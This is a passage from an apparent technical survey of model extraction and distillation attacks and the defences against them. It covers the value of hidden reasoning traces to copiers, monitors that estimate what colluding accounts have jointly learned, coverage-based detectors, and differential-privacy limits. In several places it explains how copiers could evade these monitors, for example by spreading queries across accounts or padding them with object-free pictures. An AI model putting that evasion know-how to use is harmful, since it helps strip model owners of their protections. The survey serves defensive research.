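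Adding other inputs, such as unrelated photographs, helped a copier more when it had few suitable ones. Performance improved by up to 50% with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% with half. To find out why the extra inputs helped, the team built a version of the original that gave plausible but false answers whenever it was unsure of an input. With many of the extra queries, the copies then did about as well as, or worse than, copies made without them. The false answers had less effect for some of the text queries, which resembled the training data. So unrelated inputs help only to the extent that the original's answers to them also reveal how it treats realistic ones.

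These experiments may understate what some copiers gain. The simplest copier sent inputs on which the original had trained, and a model usually reproduces the true labels for its own training data, so it isn't surprising that the two sets of labels were equally useful. The paper acknowledges that some labels, such as those for medical data, can be expensive to get elsewhere. A classifier's label also contains far less information than a language model's worked solution, for which a copier may have no cheap substitute.

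Later work on language models found large gains even in students that were already extensively pretrained. Kopiczko and colleagues distilled GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, using only its visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that customers receive. Qwen3-4B improved from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Comparing the student's scores before and after distillation is much more informative than reporting only the final score, but it doesn't show how much the student would have improved by practising similar tasks without the teacher.

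Even a developer that distils may find it hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of its own pretraining. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at the Chinese company ByteDance, gave this as a reason for not distilling. He said that a large amount of good distilled data quickly improves a model, but the developers can no longer tell how good their own pretraining was. An outside provider knows even less about the copier's starting point, so it can repeat the test with a weak student and a strong one and report both gains.

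### OpenAI's comparison of two students

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a controlled comparison of two kinds of record. OpenAI's models produce a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer, but users normally see only a summary of it. The company wanted to know how much more cybersecurity skill a student model acquires from the exact reasoning.

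Both students started from the same pretrained model. One learned from the teacher's final responses, summaries and tool interactions, which users normally see. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces. The teacher's material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

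OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce examples. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that these examples included work by a teacher model on the level of Astra, OpenAI's flagship. At this stage, the student with the exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

Both students then received a light round of reinforcement learning. After that, which student did better depended on the inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use while it works on a task. With the largest budget tested, the student with the exact traces still led. With less, the student that had seen only summaries did slightly better, according to 新智元. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage of exact traces persisted at "higher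 inference budgets".

A provider that tested only with a small budget would have concluded that the hidden reasoning was no use to a copier. Perhaps the student with the exact traces had learned to reason at length, as its teacher does, and a small budget cut that reasoning short. Whatever the reason, the provider should test at several budgets, up to the largest that the copier could use.

According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. 新智元 makes the stronger claim that the experiment proves exact traces teach a student to generalise, but the result after reinforcement learning was too mixed to support that.

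OpenAI designed, ran and reported the study itself, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning hidden. Outsiders can't repeat the study without the traces. OKDIARIO and Asianet Newsable report which student led but not by how much. Both students learned from the teacher, so comparing them shows only what the exact traces add to a record that already contains answers and summaries. Measuring the total gain would require comparing each student with the pretrained model they both started from.

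Javaheri and colleagues independently found less value in the exact traces. After reinforcement learning, simple attacks that used data easily obtainable from current services improved the students' reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. This fits OpenAI's result at smaller budgets but not at the largest. The results may differ because OpenAI tested cybersecurity and used only a light round of reinforcement learning. With more reinforcement learning, the student that saw summaries might have caught up at the largest budget too.

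### How much is one more answer worth?

If a provider knew how much ability a copier gains from each distilled example, it could convert a count of queries into an estimate of harm. The before-and-after scores on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified measure the gains from whole training sets. Dividing those gains by the number of examples would give an average, which can be far from what the next example would add.

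For the image classifier in the survey by Duddu and colleagues, early answers raised the surrogate's agreement with the original far more than later ones did. Guessing among the ten categories would give about 10% agreement. The first 2,500 answers raised agreement to 78.5%, a gain of about 27 points per thousand answers. The next 22,500 raised it to 89.6%, a gain of about half a point per thousand. The average over all 25,000 was roughly three points per thousand, which understates the gain from the early answers and overstates the gain from the late ones.

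To measure the value of additional answers, the provider can train students on increasingly large parts of the pooled record and plot their ability. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, further queries would help the group a lot. The provider can also estimate what one account contributes by comparing a student trained with that account's record to one trained without it. The comparison works badly when records overlap. If two accounts hold the same valuable answers, removing only one makes no difference, so the provider would conclude that neither contributed anything. It would have to remove both at once to measure their combined contribution.

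## Computing how much of the model a group has learned

A provider can't train and test a student for every set of accounts that might be sharing answers. Kesarwani and colleagues designed two estimates for decision trees that need less computation and that a monitor can update as queries come in. For the first, the monitor builds its own tree from a group's pooled record and checks how well it classifies examples whose class is known. For the second, the monitor records which part of the input space the group has explored, which requires no training.

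In their setting, a cloud company runs the monitor as a service for the model's owner. The monitor needs at least partial information about the original tree, and more information improves its estimates. The owner sets a threshold and receives a warning when the extraction status of an account or group exceeds it.

### Training a tree on the pooled record

For the first method, the owner gives the monitor a validation set $S$, a collection of examples with known classes that resembles the training data. Entropy measures how mixed the classes are. If $p_i$ is the share of the examples that belong to class $i$, then

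$$H(S)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is zero if all the examples belong to one class, and one bit if they are split evenly between two. A tree $T$ sorts the validation set into its leaves, with the subset $S_l$ ending up in leaf $l$. The tree's information gain is the amount by which this sorting reduces the entropy:

$$IG(S,T)=H(S)-\sum_{l}\frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,H(S_l)$$

The monitor trains a tree $T_G$ on the pooled record of group $G$ and compares its gain with that of the original tree $T_O$:

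$$\text{status}_G=100\cdot\frac{IG(S,T_G)}{IG(S,T_O)}$$

For example, a validation set might have eight items, four of class A and four of class B, which the original tree separates perfectly. The set's entropy is one bit, and so is the original tree's gain. One account's tree puts the four A items and two of the B items in one leaf, and the other two B items in a second leaf. The second leaf is pure. The first has an entropy of 0.918 bits and holds six of the eight items, so 0.689 bits remain and the gain is 0.311 bits. If the account pools its record with another's, the new tree misplaces only one B item.

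| Tree | Leaves | Entropy left | Gain | Status | Items classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | (4A, 4B) | 1 | 0 | 0% | 4 of 8 |
| One account | (4A, 2B) and (2B) | 0.689 | 0.311 | 31% | 6 of 8 |
| Pooled record | (4A, 1B) and (3B) | 0.451 | 0.549 | 55% | 7 of 8 |
| Original | (4A) and (4B) | 0 | 1 | 100% | 8 of 8 |

The last column, which assumes that each leaf predicts its most common class, shows that extraction status differs from fidelity. The single account's tree agrees with the original on 75% of the items, but its extraction status is only 31%. Part of the difference is that a tree with no splits gets half the items right by always giving the same answer, yet its information gain is zero.

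The gain depends only on how a tree groups the validation items, not on the class it assigns to each leaf. A tree that put each of the eight items in its own leaf would score 100% even if all its predictions were wrong. The monitor's trees learn from the original's real answers, so they should seldom be that bad. But a tree with many leaves can still show some gain just by splitting a small validation set into very small groups.

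The status can exceed 100% because the method uses the true classes of the validation items, and the original may get some of them wrong. If the original sorted the eight items into (3A, 1B) and (1A, 3B), its gain would be only 0.189 bits. A pooled tree that produced the (4A, 1B) and (3B) split would have a status of about 290%. This is mainly a danger with small validation sets, where a few lucky splits have a large effect.

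The owner can check the validation set before handing it over. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest training a tree on $S$ and measuring how well it sorts the confidential training set $Tr$:

$$\text{Score}(S)=\frac{IG(Tr,\,T_S)}{H(Tr)}$$

Here $T_S$ is the tree trained on the validation set. A low score means the validation set contains little information about the task, perhaps because nearly all its items belong to a few classes. The owner can report the score with the monitor's estimates as a measure of confidence in them.

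The main drawback of the first method is that the monitor has to store every query and train a new tree for each set of accounts it assesses. Its advantage for groups is that overlapping queries need no special treatment. If two accounts sent the same queries, the second account adds no new information to the pooled tree's training data, so the status hardly changes.

### Boxes inside the original's leaves

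The second method uses the shape of a decision tree's leaves. If all the features are numeric, each leaf is a box in the input space, such as "income between 20,000 and 50,000 and age between 30 and 45". For each account and leaf, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each feature among the account's queries in that leaf. These values define a smaller box inside the leaf. When a new query arrives, the monitor finds its leaf and, if the query lies outside the account's box there, extends the box to include it.

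These summaries stay the same size however long an account keeps querying. For a tree with 200 leaves and 14 features, the monitor stores 5,600 numbers per account, two for each combination of leaf and feature.

To turn the boxes into an extraction status, the monitor first computes the volume of the box in each leaf $l$, where $d$ is the number of features:

$$V_l=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\left(\text{max}_{lj}-\text{min}_{lj}\right)$$

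Next it adds up the volumes for all leaves that give the same class $c$ and divides by the total volume $V_c$ that the original tree assigns to this class. Finally, it weights each class by $p_c$, its share of the training data:

$$E_c=\frac{\sum_{l\in c}V_l}{V_c},\qquad \text{status}=100\sum_c p_c\,E_c$$

Suppose a tree approves loans in two leaves with a combined area of 400 and refuses them in one leaf with an area of 600, and 80% of the training examples were approvals. An account whose boxes cover 160 of the approval area and 60 of the refusal area has explored 40% of one class and 10% of the other. Its status is $0.8\times40\%+0.2\times10\%=34\%$. Without the class weights, it would be $220/1000=22\%$.

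The weights correct only for differences between classes. Within a class, a large leaf that few customers reach still counts for more than a small one that many reach. Volume can be a very misleading measure, as with the copied spam filter, which did much worse on realistic inputs than on evenly drawn ones. A provider could instead calculate the explored share of each leaf and weight it by the share of training examples that reach that leaf.

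The monitor combines two accounts by merging their boxes. Kesarwani and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing instead of a formula, but the natural rule is to take the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums for each feature. This gives the same box that a single account would have if it had sent all the queries.

The merged box can be much larger than the two boxes combined. For example, in a leaf that runs from 0 to 10 on both features, account A's queries might span the square from 0 to 4 and account B's the square from 6 to 10. Each square covers 16% of the leaf, but the merged box runs from 0 to 10 on both features, so the two accounts' joint coverage is 100%.

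This conclusion is justified if the service returns the leaf's identity with each answer, as BigML does, even though neither account has sent a query anywhere near the centre. Account A has received the leaf's identity at the lower left corner, and account B has received the same identity at the upper right. Since every leaf is a box, all the inputs between the two corners must belong to it. The group therefore knows the original model's answer to every input in the leaf, while each account on its own can be certain of only 16% of them.

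If the service returns only the class, the group can't draw this conclusion. Both accounts may have received a "yes" for inputs in different leaves, with a "no" leaf between them. A monitor that knows the leaves would still merge the boxes and report 100%, which overstates what the group can be sure of.

The number of features also matters. If an account sends $m$ random queries to a leaf, its box spans on average a share $(m-1)/(m+1)$ of each feature's range, and the expected share of the leaf's volume is

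$$\left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 19 random queries, the box spans 90% of each range. It covers 81% of the volume with two features, 48% with seven, and 2% with 37. A thousand queries to the same leaf would raise the last figure to 93%, but a tree with many leaves may need very many random queries before each leaf receives a thousand. The box contains only the inputs on which the copier doesn't need to guess. A surrogate trained on the same record also guesses the answers outside the box, so it would probably do much better than 2%.

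Volume has no meaning for features such as occupation or colour, so the second method works only for numerical ones.

### Searching for the best-informed accounts

Both methods give a status for any group the monitor examines. Kesarwani and colleagues also wanted the monitor to find the $k$ accounts that have together learned the most about the model. Computing the status of every group of that size is impractical, because 1,000 accounts form 8.25 trillion groups of five, which would take about 260 years to check at one millisecond each.

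They propose a greedy search instead. The monitor first picks the account with the highest status. Then it tries adding each of the remaining accounts, keeps the one that gives the highest combined status, and repeats this until it has $k$ accounts. For five accounts out of 1,000, this requires

$$1000+999+998+997+996=4990$$

evaluations, or about five seconds at the same speed. Larger groups are still manageable. A search for 50 accounts takes 48,775 evaluations, and it also produces the results for all smaller sizes along the way. The provider can plot the status against the number of accounts without having to guess the size of the group in advance.

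Kesarwani and colleagues say that the second method can find the group of accounts with the most information in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at a manageable rate with the number of accounts. The greedy search is that fast, but they don't prove that it finds the best group, and sometimes it doesn't.

A standard result in optimisation gives greedy searches a guarantee under two conditions. Adding an account must never lower the score, and there must be diminishing returns, so that an account never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group contained in it. Let $F^*$ be the score of the best group of $k$ accounts and $F$ the score of the group chosen so far. Adding all $k$ members of the best group would raise the score to at least $F^*$. Because of diminishing returns, the amounts that they would add individually must sum to at least $F^*-F$, so at least one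 of them adds $(F^*-F)/k$ or more. The greedy search picks an account that adds at least that much, and the remaining gap shrinks each time to at most $1-1/k$ of its previous size. After $k$ steps,

$$F\ge\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right]F^*$$

This comes to at least 75% of the best score for two accounts, 67% for five, and never less than 63%.

Coverage satisfies both conditions if the monitor counts the regions the accounts have visited, as in the example with 1,000 regions. Coverage computed from merged boxes doesn't satisfy the second condition. In the 10-by-10 leaf, account B adds 16 percentage points to an empty group but 84 to a group that already contains A.

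If we add an account C whose queries span the square from 3 to 8 on both features, which is 25% of the leaf, the greedy search starts with C because C has the highest individual status.

| Group | Merged box | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 16% |
| B | 6 to 10 | 16% |
| C | 3 to 8 | 25% |
| C and B | 3 to 10 | 49% |
| C and A | 0 to 8 | 64% |
| A and B | 0 to 10 | 100% |

The greedy search then adds A and reports 64%, although A and B together cover the whole leaf. The error grows with more features. If the three accounts span the same ranges on each of seven features, the search still picks C and A, whose merged box fills only 21% of the leaf, while A and B still fill all of it. A provider with a warning threshold of 50% would miss A and B.

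The monitor could catch this case by first checking all pairs, which takes 499,500 evaluations for 1,000 accounts, and then starting the greedy search from the best pair. But a copier can also create groups in which no pair stands out. Suppose a leaf has three features, and three accounts start from the same corner. Each account varies a different feature across its full range and leaves the other two unchanged. A box with no width in one direction has no volume, so every account and every pair has a status of zero, even though the three accounts together span the whole leaf. Copiers could easily produce this pattern by accident, because the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues changes one feature at a time, and an operator might well assign each account its own feature.

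Averaging the features' explored shares instead of multiplying them would avoid these zeros. Each of the three accounts would then score a third, and the group would score 100%. The score would no longer be a share of the input space, but the search would have nonzero scores to compare.

The first method has a similar weakness. An account that has received only "yes" answers, or only "no" answers, produces a tree with a single leaf, which has no information gain. This is true even if combining the records of two such accounts would produce a perfect copy. In the published pseudocode, the search adds an account only if the gain is above zero, so if all accounts were like this, it would never pick a first member and would report a status of 0%. A copier can't know the answers in advance, but it could use its surrogate to predict them and send the queries it expects to get "yes" and "no" answers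 through different accounts.

The first method can also violate the other condition, because a tree retrained on more data may sort the validation set less well. When that happens, the pseudocode still adds a $k$-th account and returns the lower figure, so a provider should keep the highest status found at any step.

The search for the best-informed group returns a group whether or not its members have ever shared an answer, so its result does not by itself show that they colluded.

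### Tests on four trees

Kesarwani and colleagues tested both methods on four decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues had trained and deployed on BigML.

| Dataset | What the tree predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Pattern | A US state, from tax records | 191,283 | 37 | 51 |
| GSS Survey | A person's level of happiness | 51,020 | 7 | 3 |
| Email Importance | Whether Gmail marks a message as important | 4,709 | 14 | 2 |
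| Steak Survey | How a person likes steak cooked | 412 | 12 | 5 |

Each validation set was a random sample of the training data, 5% to 10% of the size of the dataset. For the steak survey, that is only about 20 to 40 people across five classes, so a few of them could noticeably change the status.

Some of the simulated copiers sent random queries and trained a tree on the answers, and the rest used the path-finding attack. The monitor had no information about which strategy a copier was using.

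For individual accounts, the team compared the extraction status with the fidelity of the copier's model on realistic inputs. With the path-finding attack, the first method initially gave a status well above the copier's fidelity, but the two figures moved closer together as the number of queries grew. They differed because this copier uses only the leaf rules it has already recovered, while the monitor trains a tree on all the copier's queries. A more skilled copier could also train on all of them, so the higher figure may be the better estimate of how much the queries reveal.

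The monitor's own tree sometimes had lower fidelity than expected, because path-finding queries are distributed differently from the training data. The second method followed the copier's fidelity more closely for both strategies. The team did not use it on one dataset, which had several non-numerical features.

For groups, the team tested the second method with the path-finding attack and the first with random queries, but did not report the other two combinations. Under the second method, the status was 28% for one of the ten attacking accounts, 51% for three and 69% for five. The second and third accounts added an average of 11.5 percentage points each, and the fourth and fifth added an average of 9 each. The status also rose similarly under the first method with random queries.

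These increases suggest diminishing returns, at least on average, so the greedy search may work reasonably well when all accounts run the same attack. The team could have checked this against an exhaustive search, since ten accounts form only 252 groups of five, but they report no such comparison.

The evidence for groups is also weaker than for individual accounts because the team compared individual statuses with the fidelity of actual copies, but reported only the monitor's output for groups. We can't tell from a status of 69% for five accounts how good a copy they could have built. All ten accounts were attackers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm about ordinary customers. Although the paper describes both methods as requiring little computation, the 2017 version gives no running times.

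The 2018 version by Kesarwani and colleagues adds results for neural networks. In 2017, they had planned to explore proxy models for such networks, which are simpler models that the monitor would use in place of the original. A proxy tree would supply the leaves that a neural network lacks, but the status would then describe how much the group has learned about the proxy, which may differ from the original.

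IBM, where three of the four authors worked, applied for a patent on the idea in May 2018 and received it in March 2024. *Providing the status of model extraction in the presence of colluding users* (Kesarwani, Arya and Mehta, 2024) describes a system that summarises each user's inputs, compares the summaries with the boundaries of the model's classes and alerts the owner to suspicious users. The system is close to the second method.

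### Coverage inside a neural network

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, and computes its answer from that vector rather than dividing its inputs into boxes. Inputs that the network treats as similar usually have similar feature vectors, so a monitor can measure coverage over these vectors instead of the raw inputs.

Li, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, did this for object detectors, models that locate and name the objects in a picture. Object detectors discard low-confidence detections, so a picture unlike the training data usually returns nothing useful. Someone copying the model therefore has to send realistic pictures that include as many kinds of object as possible. Li and colleagues expected honest customers to send a narrower range of pictures,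 so they looked for accounts whose coverage grew unusually fast.

Their monitor first needs a set of reference points, called anchors. The original network's feature vectors are too crowded in some areas and too sparse in others, so the team attached a small extra layer and trained it to place similar pictures close together and spread the rest out evenly. They then went through the training pictures one by one and kept a picture as an anchor only if it differed enough from all the anchors chosen so far, which gave about 20,000 anchors.

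A query covers an anchor if their feature vectors are similar enough. Let $C_i$ be 1 if an account has covered anchor $i$ and 0 if it hasn't, and let $N_A$ be the number of anchors. After $n$ queries, the account's coverage and average growth rate are

$$\text{Cov}=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}C_i,\qquad v=\frac{\text{Cov}}{n}$$

(The published definition of $C_i$ swaps 0 and 1, presumably a misprint, since coverage would then fall as an account explores more.) If $v$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the account as suspicious. It then slightly falsifies the positions of large objects and checks whether the account starts sending fewer pictures of them, as a copier guided by a surrogate would.

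Li and colleagues tested the system on general photographs, driving scenes and aerial images, with four types of detector. Each test had eight attackers and 20 honest users. The better of the full system's two versions classified 86% to 100% of users correctly and wrongly flagged at most two honest users. Using coverage growth alone was less reliable and wrongly flagged one to five honest users. With the monitor running, queries took about 10% to 23% longer to answer.

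The system also identified attackers while their surrogates still scored only 0.037 to 0.092 on a standard measure of object detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Attackers who knew about the defence could partly evade it by adding pictures without objects or sending only pictures of common types of object. In those tests, the system correctly classified 71% to 93% of users.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes one account per attacker. However, their anchors would also work for groups. An anchor is covered by the group if any member has covered it, so for a group $G$,

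$$\text{Cov}(G)=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}\max_{u\in G}C_{u,i}$$

where $C_{u,i}$ is the entry for account $u$ and anchor $i$. The monitor would need only one bit per anchor, or about 2.5 kilobytes per account. This measure also has diminishing returns, because an account adds only the anchors that the others haven't covered. The greedy search would therefore always reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, a guarantee that the merged boxes lack.

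The growth rate, by contrast, would be a poor measure for groups. For example, the 20,000 anchors might fall into ten subjects of 2,000 each, and ten accounts might each send 5,000 pictures of a different subject and cover all its anchors. Each account would then have a coverage of 10% and a growth rate of 0.002% per query. The group would have a coverage of 100% after 50,000 queries, so its growth rate would also be 0.002% per query.

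Large groups can look less suspicious than small ones. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the growth rate over $n$ queries can't exceed $1/n$. With a threshold of 0.01% per query, no pooled record of more than 10,000 queries could set off the alarm. A provider that wants to know how much a group has learned should use the coverage itself.

Even then, a covered anchor is weaker evidence of what the copier has learned than a filled leaf. If two queries to a decision tree return the same leaf, the copier knows the answer for every input between them. The copier can't be certain of this with a neural network, because its answers may change between two similar pictures. The method also gives common and rare scenes roughly equal weight, because it rejects training pictures that resemble an existing anchor. The provider could correct for this by weighting each anchor by the number of ordinary queries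 near it.

Other detectors use feature vectors to judge how suspicious an account is. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises each class of training images by the average of their feature vectors and how the vectors vary around it. It does the same for each account's most recent queries and measures how far the two summaries differ. In one test, the model was trained on CIFAR-10, honest users sent images from the same set, and attackers sent images from a related set with 100 categories. The method separated honest users from attackers almost perfectly with only eight queries per account. When the two sets were swapped, it needed 256 queries and wrongly flagged 11% of honest traffic when set to catch 95% of attack traffic.

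This score can't be used to estimate what an account has learned. Mei and colleagues keep only the latest queries, so an account that has been copying for months may score the same as one that started today. They also assume that attackers have few images resembling the training data, since someone with plenty of them would have little reason to copy the model. Li and colleagues instead assume that attackers send realistic pictures and cover more of them than anyone else. If attackers do have such pictures, each query may teach them more about how the model handles realistic inputs while making Mei and colleagues' detector less likely to flag the account.

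Measuring what a group of accounts has learned, rather than a single account, is still unusual. *FDINet* (2023) compares how accounts' queries deviate from the training data to identify colluding accounts, which is a different task from measuring what they have learned together. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues report that defences still mostly assume an attack comes from a single client.

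## Setting an upper limit on what a group could have learned

A surrogate that the provider trains on a pooled record gives only a lower limit on how good a copy the group could build. To get an upper limit that holds whatever the group does with its answers, the provider can count the bits in those answers. Differential privacy, a theory about how much answers reveal of the data behind them, also gives limits, but usually for the training data and not the model.

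### Counting the bits in the answers

An answer that names one of $C$ classes carries at most $\log_2 C$ bits. A pooled record $T$ of $n$ answers therefore reveals at most this much about the model $M$:

$$I(M;T)\le n\log_2 C$$

Five accounts with 1,000 queries each on a ten-class model receive at most about 16,600 bits. This limit holds however the accounts divide the queries, even if they choose each query based on earlier answers. If the service always returns the same answer to the same input, the provider needs to count only distinct inputs.

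A model with one million parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 million bits, nearly a thousand times as much. The group therefore can't recover an arbitrary setting of the parameters, but it may still be able to build a model that gives nearly the same answers. Many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the answers. Other differences between settings affect only the answers to inputs that no customer sends. The group also starts with some knowledge, such as what the model is for and what its inputs look like.

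Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) copied a network that recognises handwritten digits in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. The network's 431,080 parameters, at 32 bits each, take up 13.8 million bits. A copy trained on 10,000 labels, which carry at most 33,200 bits, agreed with the original on 98.7% of test images. A method that also learns from unlabelled images needed only 100 labels and 100 further images to produce a copy with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the original. Those labels carry at most 332 bits, about as much as 42 characters of plain text, and nearly everything else in the copy came from the images and the training method.

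The number of bits a copier needs depends on how many models were plausible at the start. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), a paper about outside auditors who test a model for bias, measures leakage by counting the candidate models that still fit the answers. If 1,000 candidates shrink to 20, the answers have leaked

$$\log_2\frac{1000}{20}\approx 5.64\text{ bits}$$

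A copier with a list of 1,000 candidate models needs just under ten bits to identify the right one. Three answers that each name one of ten classes can carry that much, so in the best case the copier would need only three queries.

More detailed answers raise the limit quickly. Ten probabilities of 32 bits each could carry up to 320 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a single label chosen from ten classes. A language model's answer of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to 16,600 bits, the same as all 5,000 labels in the first example. The answer would reveal less than that about the model, because most of a text is predictable and language models usually pick their words partly at random.

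### Privacy of the training records is not secrecy of the model

Differential privacy compares two databases, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that answers questions about the database satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in O]+\delta$$

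The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the answers depend on any one record. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, every result is at most 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person was in the database could become at most 73% sure. No calculation on the answers can raise $\varepsilon$, so the limit holds however the recipient analyzes them.

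For a prediction service, the database is normally the training set, and the guarantee covers the individual training records, not the model. A provider could add noise during training so that the finished model satisfies $\varepsilon=1$, then publish every parameter without weakening the guarantee. A group could copy that model perfectly and still learn almost nothing about any one person in the training data. *AUTOLYCUS* reports a related test, with noise added to the training data at $\varepsilon$ between 1 and about 1.1. The noise didn't prevent extraction and had no significant effect on the decision boundaries.

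A provider could try to protect the model itself by replacing $D$ and $D'$ with any two models the copier considers possible. With $\delta=0$, the whole pooled record would then contain at most $\varepsilon/\ln 2$ bits about the model, or 1.44 bits for $\varepsilon=1$. But customers pay for answers that depend on the model, so a service that revealed so little would be useless to them.

Some research on colluding users instead protects the users' own questions. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) shows how to keep each analyst's questions private from the other analysts, even if those others collude or register multiple accounts.

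### When accounts with separate budgets pool their answers

A privacy budget is the largest $\varepsilon$ that a provider allows a user to accumulate. If several users receive answers with independent noise and pool them, basic composition adds their values of $\varepsilon$ and of $\delta$. Five accounts at $\varepsilon=1$ therefore reach up to $\varepsilon=5$ together. The factor of 2.72 becomes 148, and the person who started at 50% could become 99.3% sure.

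According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), separate privacy budgets for each user protect the data only as long as users don't share information. A single shared budget protects the data even if users pool their findings, but many independent groups would use it up very quickly. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that gives each analyst a separate, equal budget, so colluding analysts could together exceed the limit that applies to each.

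The sum of the accounts' budgets can be too low a limit. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which describes a system for measuring the effect of advertisements, proves a limit for colluding advertisers of twice the sum of their budgets, because they can use what they already know when designing their queries. The factor of two disappears if no query draws on another colluder's public data. Otherwise, five accounts with $\varepsilon=1$ each could reach a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10.

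Advanced composition, a standard result, often gives a lower total when there are many small losses. For $k$ answers with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each, and an extra allowance $\delta'$, the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With $\delta'$ at one in a million, the formula gives 20 for five accounts at $\varepsilon=1$, which is worse than the 5 from simply adding. But if each account's loss comes from 1,000 queries at 0.001 each, applying the formula to all 5,000 queries gives 0.38. The provider should therefore record the loss from each query and combine those losses rather than the accounts' totals. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) similarly recommends advanced composition for adding up losses over time, but not for combining the few entries in a table of analysts.

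Zhang and He also show how to avoid adding up the members' losses. They observe that a colluding group's total loss is at least the largest member's $\varepsilon$ and at most the sum of all the members' $\varepsilon$. Their system reaches the lower figure by reusing noise. If Alice may have an answer to a query at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and Bob may have one to the same query at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the system computes a noisy answer for Alice, then adds more noise to it and gives the result to Bob. Alice learns nothing new from Bob's answer, so their combined loss is 0.5. With independent noise it would be up to 0.8.

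The saving grows as they continue. Suppose Bob later requests the answer at 0.7 and Alice at 0.6. The system spends another 0.2 to improve its hidden answer and derives both new answers from it. The total is now 0.7, compared with 2.1 under independent noise and basic composition. In one of Zhang and He's tests, sharing the noise raised query time only from 1.37 to 3.46 milliseconds. However, improving the answer in stages leaves it somewhat noisier than spending the same budget at once.

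*Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) describes a way to keep a group's combined budget within a constant factor of its highest member's. For example, a provider could prepare independent noisy releases at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and give each user the best one they are entitled to. A group that held all four would have a combined budget of 15, less than twice the largest, however many members it had.

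These methods keep losses from adding up only when accounts ask for the same thing. A prediction service could give everyone the same noisy answer to a given input, but 5,000 different inputs would still add 5,000 losses. Zhang and He reduce this problem by answering many questions from one noisy table of counts. This is harder to do for a model with an enormous number of possible inputs.

### Hiding the decision boundary

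BDPL, the label-flipping defence by Zheng and colleagues, applies a kind of differential privacy to the model instead of its training records. In *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues extended BDPL from two classes to several and tested it on image networks.

The provider chooses a distance $\Delta$, and every input closer than that to the boundary counts as sensitive. To find out whether a query is sensitive, the defence moves each feature up and down by $\Delta$ and checks whether the model's label changes. For any two sensitive inputs with true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ and returned labels $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$, the definition requires

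$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[y_1=y_2\mid\tilde y_1,\tilde y_2]}{\Pr[y_1\ne y_2\mid\tilde y_1,\tilde y_2]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The copier should be almost unable to tell whether the two inputs lie on the same side of the boundary. If the service keeps each true label with probability $p$ and both labels are equally likely beforehand, seeing two matching answers gives odds of $p^2+(1-p)^2$ to $2p(1-p)$ that the true labels match. Setting this ratio to $e^\varepsilon$ and solving gives

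$$p=\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the setting in most of the tests, $p$ is 53.5%, so sensitive answers are little better than coin flips.

Zheng and colleagues first attacked eight combinations of task and model, including logistic regressions and small neural networks. The defence reduced the copies' fidelity by up to 12 percentage points, and by 5 or 6 for the most complicated networks. In seven of the eight cases, it flipped fewer than 20% of ordinary test answers, but that could still make up to a fifth of customers' answers wrong. On two image networks, fidelity fell by only 1.5 points when the copier chose unrelated photographs at random, and by 4 and 2.7 points when it searched for the boundary.

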